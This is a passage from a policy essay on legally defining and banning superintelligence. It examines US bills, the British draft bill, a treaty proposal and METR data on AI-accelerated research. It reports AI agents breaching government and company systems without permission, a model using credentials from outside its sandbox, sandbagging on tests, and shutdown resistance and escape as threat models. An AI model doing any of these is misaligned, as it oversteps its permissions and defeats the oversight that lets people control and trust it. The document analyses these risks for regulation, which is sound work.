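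Prosecutors found the rule slow and expensive to use. Each new jury had to assess the chemistry itself, with inconsistent results. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, in its brief supporting the defendant in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), complained that appeals courts used markedly different tests of similarity because scientists had not agreed on one. Defence lawyers have an interest in saying so, but prosecutors had similar complaints. The Supreme Court ruled 9–0 for the defendant (SCOTUSblog, *McFadden v. United States*), holding that prosecutors must prove that a seller knew the substance was regulated.

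A ban on anything "substantially similar to a superintelligence" would probably work less well than a similar ban on chemicals. Chemists can at least draw both molecules and compare them, but nobody has a superintelligence to compare an AI system with.

In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned a whole class of relatives of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, based on their structure. Congress extended the order ten times and made it permanent in July 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), the class contains thousands of chemicals, many with unknown effects. Critics say the class may include inactive substances and leave out dangerous opioids with a different structure. Like the structure-based ban, a limit on the computation used to train an AI system is easy to check, but it can cover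 a harmless system and miss a dangerous one that took less computation to train.

It is hard to say how well the class ban has worked. Courts sentenced only three people for trafficking drugs in the class during the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years. The low number might mean the ban deterred chemists, but most traffickers were dealing in fentanyl itself anyway.

### What "easily be modified" leaves open

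Both US proposals use ease of conversion, rather than similarity, as the test. U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 defines a superintelligence as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" all three listed characteristics. The summary by Sanders and Casar repeats the phrase but applies it only to the first half of their definition, which concerns breadth. The second half covers systems that "have sufficient capabilities" to disempower humanity. Read literally, that half excludes a system that lacks one necessary ability, even if someone could quickly add it. The sponsors could fix this by applying the phrase to both halves.

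Neither document defines "easily", and how easy a change is depends first on who makes it. The justices in the gun case considered a beginner with ordinary tools, which makes sense for a product that thousands of people might buy and finish. The 2023 chip rule covered some weaker chips because "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use them to train large AI systems. The chip rule's approach suits superintelligence better, since a single laboratory that completed the conversion could cause the harm. S. 2938 offers some support for this approach, because it requires testers with expertise comparable to that of "sophisticated malicious actors".

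The relevant actor also depends on who has access to the system. Anyone, including a rich company or a hostile government, can retrain a model if its developer has published the weights (the numbers that training produces). If the model stays on the developer's computers, customers can usually add only instructions and tools, but the developer and anyone who steals the weights can still retrain it.

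The word "modified" should include added tools as well as further training. Some additions improve a model's results with very little effort and no retraining. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test depending on the setup, and web search raised its total on the 50 physics calculations from 46 to 49. Fable 5.2 corrected each fault in its version of Auden's course within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, though it needed someone to notice the faults.

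Other weaknesses are much harder to remove. Even with extra reasoning, Astra remained far behind people at quick visual judgments, and GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4 at storing long-term memories. Some skills fall between these extremes, and a developer could add them through further training at a known price. Developers probably know those prices best and have little reason to publish them. S. 2938 would let the Energy Secretary demand a developer's training data, model weights and details of how it trained the system, which would help officials estimate the prices themselves.

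### Three reasons a weakness might remain

Some weaknesses remain because nobody yet knows how to fix them. Suppose this is true of the invented system's low score at learning on the job. The system then can't "easily be modified" to do better, so the weakness should count in the developer's favour for as long as it lasts, though one published discovery could soon make it easy to fix.

A developer may leave a second kind of weakness alone for commercial reasons. Hardly anyone would pay for translation from Faroese into Basque, so a company might never train its system to do it well. A third kind exists because the developer wants to avoid the law. Another company might train its system to translate Faroese badly so that it fails the all-tasks test. The two systems could translate equally badly, so an investigator would need budgets, emails and training records to tell which company did it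 on purpose.

Internal records can be good evidence of motive. Prosecutors in the Volkswagen case described a meeting at which a manager approved the project knowing that the cars could pass emissions tests only with the cheating software. But an AI ban that depended entirely on motive would reward developers for writing less down. It would also treat two equally dangerous systems differently if their developers had different motives.

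The Sanders–Casar summary proposes penalties for anyone who attempts to "circumvent" the ban, a word that needs careful definition. Nvidia deliberately stayed below the 2022 limits, just as drivers watch their speed to stay below the speed limit. If keeping a system below the threshold on purpose were a crime, developers could not safely comply. The offence should instead cover deception, such as hiding a stronger copy of the system or lying about how quickly a weakness could be removed.

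### A cost-of-removal rule

A legislator could define "easily" by the cost of removing a weakness, whatever the reason for it:

A system counts as ahead of people in a task family if someone with access to it could use known methods to raise it above human level in that family within a fixed time and budget. The same budget has to cover the improvements in all task families combined.

The single budget matters because a list of cheap repairs can add up to a major project. Suppose, again with invented figures, that bringing the system above human level would take $4 million and two months for visual puzzles, and $60 million and ten months for running an event. Suppose also that nobody knows how to fix its learning on the job.

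The rule can also be applied to a weakened copy of the later version. That version led in nine families until its developer lowered its forecasting score from 1.1 to 0.8 to avoid the ban. The developer kept the old weights, so it could restore the score in a day for $10,000.

| System | Families led now | With $10 million and 90 days | With $100 million and one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
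| Later version with weakened forecasting | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

If "essentially all" means 90%, neither system currently scores high enough to count as a superintelligence. The rule would cover the weakened system but not the original under the smaller budget, and both under the larger one. If the test required all tasks, the rule would cover neither at any budget, because each system has a weakness that no existing method can remove. A cost-of-removal rule can therefore stop developers from keeping weaknesses that are cheap to remove, but an all-tasks ban still would not apply to a system with one weakness that can't be removed.

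The larger budget seems better suited to preventing catastrophe, because a government or a large company could easily spend $100 million on a system this powerful. A developer could fairly object that the law would punish it for what a much richer organisation might do. That objection is strong if the developer keeps the weights secure but weak if it publishes them, so the budget could depend on who can obtain the system.

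Prices also change. If the cost and time of each repair halved every year, the original system would fall within the smaller budget after three years without being modified. The law would need regular reassessments, and anyone holding a newly covered system would need notice and time to hand it over or delete it before facing prosecution.

Proving how much work the repairs take is harder than it was with the gun kit, because regulators can't safely assemble a superintelligence to see how long it takes. They could instead test the repairs separately, by training one copy of the original system on visual puzzles and another on running an event. Each copy would then lead in eight families, below a threshold of nine. This would show how much work each repair takes, but not whether both would work in one system.

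If a system needs only one repair to meet the legal definition, even this test would create the system the law forbids. Officials would have to rely on smaller models, the developer's records and expert estimates. This evidence may be enough to justify an order to stop, but it seems a weak basis for a prison sentence.

### When a deliberate limit should count

One objection to this rule is that a ban should encourage deliberately limited systems. A research assistant with no biology capabilities may be safer than one that could help design a pathogen. If the law treated every deliberate limit as an attempt to evade the ban, developers would have less reason to build safer products. The Sanders–Casar summary implies that some limited systems would remain in use, because the new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as conducting unauthorised cyberattacks.

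The cost-of-removal rule addresses much of this objection, because it ignores only limits that can be removed within a set budget and time. Suppose a developer could either train the invented system to refuse questions about biology or leave biology out of its training data. A thief could undo the refusals in a week for $50,000, but would need 14 months and $150 million to teach the system the missing biology. If the rule set a budget of $100 million and one year, only the second limit would count, so the developer would have a reason to choose that more durable limit.

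A limit that survives retraining can still fail in other ways. A system trained without biology textbooks might become competent in biology after someone gives it a library and a search tool, so testers should try tools and further training together. They should also check whether the developer has kept a copy without the limit, because someone could then get around the limit by stealing a file.

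Even a durable limit may not make a system safer. On its present scores, the invented system would lead in three families instead of seven if it permanently lost security research, biology, persuasion and AI research. It would also lead in three if it instead lost mathematics, software, persuasion and forecasting, but those three would be security research, biology and AI research. The two versions would score the same under a breadth test, although the second is far more dangerous. A deliberate limit should therefore qualify for an exemption only if it is durable and removes enough of a dangerous capability cluster that the remaining abilities could not cause a catastrophe.

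## Capability tests and incidents as evidence of danger before full breadth

A ban could depend on how much damage a system can do rather than how many things it does well. Several proposals already take this approach, and events in 2026 provide some evidence about whether it is needed.

### Why a few abilities can be enough

A harmful plan fails if the attacker lacks any ability it requires, but the attacker doesn't need any others. Suppose a criminal group wants an AI system to shut down a region's power grid for ransom. The system must find flaws in the grid's software, write programs that exploit them, trick employees into giving up passwords and predict how the operators will respond. The table gives invented requirements for a quick attack and a year-long campaign.

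| Ability | Needed for a quick attack | Needed for a year-long campaign | Invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security research | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Software | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Persuasion | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Forecasting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Learning on the job | Not needed | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The system can carry out the quick attack, and being poor at visual puzzles and running an event doesn't make it less dangerous to the public. Yet it leads in only seven of the ten families, so a ban that starts at 90% wouldn't cover it. It can't carry out the longer campaign, because the attackers would have to adapt for months as the defenders changed their systems. The abilities that form a dangerous capability cluster therefore depend on the plan. Some of them may not have to reach human level, as the 0.8 for forecasting shows.

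The intelligence services of large countries already employ people with all of these skills, and humanity has survived. An AI system that merely matched such a team would not obviously cause a catastrophe. To do so, it would have to be much better than the team, cheap enough to run in thousands of copies, or available to people who could never hire such a team. All three are plausible, but scores above 1.0 in a few families don't establish any of them.

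The danger also depends on the defences. If the grid's operators repaired the flaws, the same system would be less dangerous even though its scores had not changed.

### Whether people can fill the gaps

Morris and colleagues suggest that a very uneven system may depend on people, which is a good reply to the argument that a limited set of abilities is enough to make a system dangerous. They point out that complex catastrophic acts, such as planning a biological attack, rarely depend on one narrow skill. The attacker has to combine reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field. A person who filled the system's gaps could notice what it was doing and stop it.

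A single gap in a system's abilities can greatly reduce its chance of completing a plan. Suppose a plan has six steps, and the system has a 90% chance of completing each of the first five but only a 10% chance of completing the sixth. If the steps are independent, the whole plan succeeds about 6% of the time. If a person takes over the sixth step and succeeds 90% of the time, the plan's chance of success rises to 53%.

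So the reply works only if nobody is willing to help. It is most convincing for an AI system acting against everyone's wishes, which would have to deceive or pay its helpers, any of whom might call the police. It is much less convincing for misuse, since a terrorist who asks a system for advice is already willing to do the rest. Morris and colleagues limit their claim to the risk of a system escaping control, and they warn that a system with superhuman skill and little common sense could raise the risk of misuse and accidents.

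Other AI systems can fill gaps too. If another agent scores 0.9 at learning on the job, and the invented system can pass work to it with little loss, together they meet every requirement of the year-long campaign. A law that tested each system alone would miss this combined capability.

Morris and colleagues also think a system needs some minimum level of skills such as memory and planning before its strengths can have much effect. A system's weak abilities therefore matter, but they only need to be adequate for it to carry out a plan. A breadth test requires them to exceed human level, which may happen much later or not at all.

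### What AI systems did in 2026

The clearest public example of superhuman ability in security research is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

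Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving a scheme's strength from 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. But nobody was using HAWK, so the attack endangered no one, and a person took part throughout. The attack is strong evidence of one ability in a cluster but little evidence of the others.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI agents also breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

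Compared with a test, these breaches are better evidence that agents can get into real systems without permission. They are weaker evidence of exceptional skill, because a badly protected portal may be easy to enter. The three-month delay also shows why a regulator could not rely on incidents alone. It might hear about them late, and only if the developer chose to report them.

Laboratory biology is harder to judge from public results. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting, Medeiros and colleagues asked questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. That model is long out of date, and its successors are probably better. But making a pathogen also requires obtaining materials and doing laboratory work, and the test did not measure how much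 a model's advice would help an amateur with either.

A system's abilities can also grow while its behaviour improves. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for the newer Mythos 5.2. A law based on what a system *can* do would treat the newer model as more dangerous because it is better at finding bugs. That is reasonable if someone might steal the model and retrain it, but such a law would not recognise developers' work to make a powerful model behave well.

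### METR's review of the risk

The best evidence against an immediate danger is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals that nobody intended. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

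This counts against the claim that the best models of mid-2026 already had everything they needed to cause a catastrophe on their own. However, the review covered one company's models and did not assess deliberate misuse by people. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's reasoning supports a trigger based on danger more than one based on breadth. If limited capabilities keep the risk low, the missing capabilities must be among those that a catastrophe requires. The protection would disappear once a system gained them, even if it still did worse than people at many other tasks.

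### The British bill

The most detailed ban of this kind is a British bill. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligence, drafted it with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced it on September 8, 2026, under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a member without a government post make a short case for a new law.

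The bill is unlikely to pass. The government said it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks but that the bill wasn't the "right approach" (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills without government support usually have little chance and often serve to raise awareness (MLex, 2026, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*). More than 70 members of both Houses, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament scheduled the next debate for November 13.

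ControlAI had a draft online by May 2026, and the bill that Sobel introduced seems to keep its central definition. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives the same wording except that it has "capability" where the draft has "capabilities". Stan's description of what the bill prohibits also matches the draft. Neither article quotes the list of precursor skills, so the rest of the draft may have changed more.

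Section 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). The definition doesn't compare AI with people, so a system could meet it while failing at many other tasks, such as tic-tac-toe and chemistry.

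That is very different from the usual British description. A January 2026 briefing by the House of Lords Library calls superintelligence a hypothetical AI that could outcompete humans in "all cognitive tasks". Section 3 also does not require the system to act by itself. A program that let a hostile state disable the army's communications might therefore count as a superintelligence, although few people would call it one.

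ControlAI and Sobel proposed a different definition in an earlier amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it covers AI systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This definition is much narrower because a system must meet all three conditions. A system that could cripple Britain's defences without upending international stability would meet section 3 but not the amendment.

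### Resources and skills that come before superintelligence

Section 3 describes a system that nobody should build, so the draft also regulates what developers would need before they could build it. Section 4 covers measurable resources that are essential to a process contributing to superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to include among these resources computing capacity on chips designed mainly for AI. Selected suppliers would keep records of who used this capacity, how much they used and, where the supplier knew, for what purpose.

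Section 5 lists four skills. For each, greater proficiency should be a sign that a system is closer to superintelligence.

| Listed skill | What the system could do | A lawful use of similar abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Gain unauthorised access to computers or networks | Testing a client's security with permission |
| Manipulation | Persuade people to do things that foreseeably cause serious harm | Negotiation or counselling |
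| Acquiring money | Obtain funds, or run a business that can pay for staff and infrastructure | Running an online shop |
| High-risk technology | Design, make or buy weapons and other dangerous technology | Vaccine research |

A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it "independently", which the draft defines unusually to include cases where people merely provide resources or access, or carry out the system's instructions. This answers part of the reply from Morris and colleagues, because a developer could not argue that a system was safe just because it needed someone to open a bank account or mix the chemicals. The system would not have the skill if a human expert had to direct the important steps. The draft doesn't mention help from other AI systems, so a court would have to decide whether several connected programs were one system.

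The Medicare breach shows how sections 3 and 5 differ. An agent that gets into a government portal on its own has shown the first skill on the list, but not that it can seriously damage national security, and the minor effects suggest that this one did not come close. The HAWK result is less clear even under section 5, because Claude worked with a researcher and breaking a signature method that nobody uses doesn't give access to anything.

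The British draft bans activities designed to bring about a "material" improvement in any of the listed skills, so it could apply to work on a system that fails a breadth test. If the invented system's developer raised its score on visual puzzles from 0.9 to 1.1 and on running an event from 0.7 to 1.05, the system would lead in nine families and could cross a 90% threshold, but neither change involves a listed skill. If the developer instead raised its security research score from 1.5 to 2.5, the system would still lead in only seven families, but the draft would probably treat the work as a crime. Individuals could face life in prison, and companies a fine of £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Section 14 makes it a separate offence to work deliberately on automated AI research, as defined in section 6.

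### The draft treaty and its limits on computation

The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website has a more demanding definition, under which a superintelligence must be able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A system could disable one country's police and army long before it could do that. The second half of the Sanders–Casar definition, which covers systems able to disempower humanity, is also more demanding than the British definition.

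Yet MIRI, whose researchers wrote the book behind the website, has also used the all-tasks wording. The introduction to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". A system that could destroy humanity but translated Faroese badly would not fit that description, though it would meet the treaty's definition. A system well ahead of people at every task might fall outside the treaty's definition if governments kept it isolated and could shut it down.

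The disagreement has little practical effect, because Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would limit training computation. It would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. Training some existing public models took more computation than that limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one of that size.

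Scher and colleagues chose a low limit on training because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. They also expect better methods to make later models trained at the limit more capable, so even this limit might eventually permit a dangerous one.

The draft treaty presumes that anyone who breaks its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove a developer's aim. Its drafters considered the ban on blinding lasers, which covers weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but thought similar wording too weak for AI because it would not prevent someone from building a superintelligence by accident.

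### Aguirre's three conditions

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, suggested basing rules for AI on both danger and breadth in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre considers AI most dangerous when it combines high levels of autonomy (the ability to act without direction), generality and intelligence. The strictest rules would apply to systems strong in all three, and lighter rules to those strong in only one or two.

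Under this scheme, a remaining weakness matters only if it reduces one of the three. Poor translation from Faroese would hardly affect any of them. The invented system's score of 0.6 for learning on the job might matter, since a system that can't learn from its mistakes may need frequent direction.

Each approach leads to different errors. The table applies three of the approaches to the invented system and to two other systems, one that is ahead of people only in security research, biology, persuasion and AI research, and one that is ahead only in the remaining six families.

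| System | Ahead of people in most families? | Superintelligence under section 3 of the British draft? | In Aguirre's strictest category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented system | Yes: 7 of 10 | Yes, if its abilities could overcome the authorities | Only if it is autonomous enough |
| Ahead only in the four riskiest families | No: 4 of 10 | Yes, if its abilities could overcome the authorities | Probably not, because it is too narrow |
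| Ahead only in the other six | Yes: 6 of 10 | Probably not | Yes, if it is autonomous |

For a ban meant to prevent catastrophe, the British answers look best. But they contain a large "if", whereas anyone can count to six.

### Proving an effect before it happens

A regulator can't safely test whether a system could defeat the police and the army, but it could separately test the abilities this would require, for example by letting the system attack a copy of a power grid's network. Success in every test would not prove that the system could combine these abilities. Failure wouldn't prove much either, because a system might do badly on purpose, which the House of Lords Library calls "sandbagging".

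The British draft tries to reduce this problem. To help keep the tests secret, government inspectors could test a system without the developer watching and forbid the developer to keep details of the tests. If a listed skill was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security, the Home Secretary could order the developer to stop using the system for up to six months, even if the developer had broken no law. The Home Secretary would have to state the evidence and consider less restrictive measures. This seems a sensible way to act on uncertain evidence, since the order is temporary and doesn't punish anyone.

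The criminal provisions are harder to defend. If a developer's work has led to a material improvement in a listed skill, a court must presume that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping to do so. An improvement is material if an expert would see it as a "meaningful increase". Experts could easily disagree about whether a rise from 1.5 to 1.55 was meaningful, and official thresholds would be evidence but wouldn't settle the question. Unlike American courts, British courts can't strike down a statute for vagueness, so Parliament itself would have to make the test clear.

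The presumption could also apply to nearly every new general-purpose model. A model that reasons and writes code better will usually be better at breaking into computers, even if nobody trained it to do so. Morris and colleagues similarly expect dangerous strengths to become more likely as the floor of a model's abilities rises. The draft would then restrict far more than four skills, which supporters may welcome because general progress is one route to superintelligence. A prosecutor alleging recklessness would still have to show that the developer failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person would not have.

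### Lawful uses and missing skills

The HAWK result is an example of a dangerous ability put to good use, because it exposed the weakness before anyone relied on the method. A company that deliberately trained a model to be better at finding and exploiting such weaknesses could be committing the draft's most serious offence. It could not defend itself by showing that it intended to benefit the public or that the work was a by-product of other research.

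The skill of acquiring money covers even more of ordinary business. A company that sells an AI shopkeeper wants it to earn as much as possible, and a successful shop can pay for servers and staff. The section on high-risk technology mentions "vehicles" capable of causing physical harm, so a court could exclude a delivery van only by relying on the requirement of a "substantial risk" to public safety. The definition of manipulation is better targeted, since it covers only persuasion towards serious harm and protects lawful expression.

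The draft requires the burden of its precautions to be proportionate to the risk, but that doesn't create an exception to the offence. Legislators could help security companies by setting a level for each skill and prohibiting only systems that exceed it, or by licensing work on defence. Setting levels would also let developers improve weak systems freely, although a system just below the level in all four skills might be more dangerous than one that exceeds it in a single skill. Legislators could deal with this by lowering the levels for systems that have several of the skills.

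The list may also omit skills that matter. Introducing the bill, Sobel told Parliament that superintelligent AI would be capable of "replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down". Neither ability is among the four. A system might copy itself to new computers by hacking into them or paying for them, but a developer could improve its ability to evade a shutdown without making it noticeably better at hacking or making money.

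Section 3 would still cover a finished system that could overcome the authorities in an unexpected way, and the Home Secretary could add skills to the list if both Houses of Parliament agreed. But the emergency power applies only to listed skills. If testers discovered a dangerous skill that was not listed, the Home Secretary could not use that power until Parliament had approved the addition.

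## Measurements of AI research done by AI

Skill at AI research is the one strength that could help an AI system overcome its other weaknesses. The invented system scores 1.2 at AI research but 0.6 at learning on the job, and nobody knows how to improve its learning. If thousands of copies of the system looked for a method and found one, the next version might pass a breadth test that this one fails. Regulators who had waited for a system to pass that test would then have little time to act. This is the main reason to create a separate trigger for *automated AI research*, in which AI systems do a substantial part of AI research and development with little human direction.

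I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". But a system that is good at AI research and mediocre elsewhere could start the same process if its research can produce the abilities it lacks.

### When the feedback loop speeds up

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the process into three stages. A more capable AI does more research labour, the extra labour adds to the total research effort, and the extra effort produces a more capable AI. Progress accelerates only if the effort grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

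In the invented examples below, the first improvement takes 12 months, and each improvement doubles the research labour available. In the second row, the company has a fixed number of computers for experiments. If labour and computing matter equally, doubling the labour multiplies the total effort by the square root of two, an increase of only about 41%.

| Effort after each improvement | Effort the next one needs | Months for the first four improvements |
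|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| 1.41 times as much (fixed computing) | 1.5 times as much | 12, 12.7, 13.5, 14.3 |
| 2 times as much | 3 times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |

If the pattern in the first row continued forever, any number of improvements would fit into four years, so in practice something would have to run out. The second row differs only in the supply of computing, yet progress slows. AI companies buy more computers every year, which could prevent this slowdown, but the speed of progress would then depend on their budgets and on chip production as well as on the AI.

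### Time horizons and pretraining loss

METR defines a model's *time horizon* as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would reach 167 hours, a working month, around September 2027.

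A 27-hour horizon means that a model has a predicted 50% chance of success on tasks that take people 27 hours, not that it can work unaided for that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which describes the method used with the earlier set of tasks, explains that the horizon measures difficulty. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed.

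A model that succeeds half the time can also be consistent on individual tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR hires start without any background knowledge, like new employees, so someone who already knew the project might finish a 27-hour task much sooner.

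The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, treating the human completion times as uncertain, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, although the date when horizons reach a working month would move by only about four months.

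Other corrections have opposite effects. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range of zero to 60%.

*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the developer trains the model to be useful. It does not depend on a list of tasks. A loss of two bits means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, and a loss of one bit means two options. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on November 22, records the loss of the company's models on its own code. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026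 than from 2022 through 2025.

That result is striking because, under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in computing than the one before. But the loss doesn't show why progress sped up, since human ideas, better data and more computing would all lower it too. It also measures how well a model predicts code, which is a very different task from choosing a research project.

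### Code, surveys and research tasks

A model can write most of a company's code without making its research much faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

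Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the working week on code. If AI wrote all of it instantly, the researcher would finish the week's work in 60% of the time, a speed-up of only 1.67 times. Code quality can also fall as the amount of code rises. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard coding benchmark's automatic tests. In one of the notes, Thomas Kwa nevertheless argues from standard economic assumptions that an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' individual productivity.

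Staff surveys come closer to measuring research but are hard to trust. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees in its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticized the sample size and framing of an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used to argue that risks were low, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In another survey, 4 of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months' work on the software around it (METR, 2026).

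In controlled research tasks, AI is strong at making code run faster. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

In a more open-ended experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

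Anthropic's evidence about judgment is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had made a bad choice, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. This may show that newer models have better judgment than older ones, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly. Every AI-designed evaluation in METR's November exercise failed, which suggests that a large gap remains between models and human researchers.

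### METR's study of research at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI progress has actually sped up comes from inside Anthropic. For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, METR staff examined the company's data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

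The public estimate is based mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's models improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress.

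METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the researchers were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and they saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

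The acceleration surprised some people who study it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Doubling the overall rate of AI progress may require far more than twice as much research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, attributes progress to more training computation and better methods. If each supplied half the earlier growth and only the methods sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Researchers also need computers to test their methods. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in methods. Cotra estimates that methods are improving two to three times as fast as before, which implies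 four to nine times as much labour. The increase in labour may now need to be about tenfold, because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, points out that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. These reports agree with the study's estimate but support it only weakly, given the problems with self-reports. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing matter equally. To improve methods 2.5 times as fast, a company would need 6.25 times as much labour if the two had equal weight, but only about 3.7 times as much if labour counted for 70%.

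### Section 6 of the British bill

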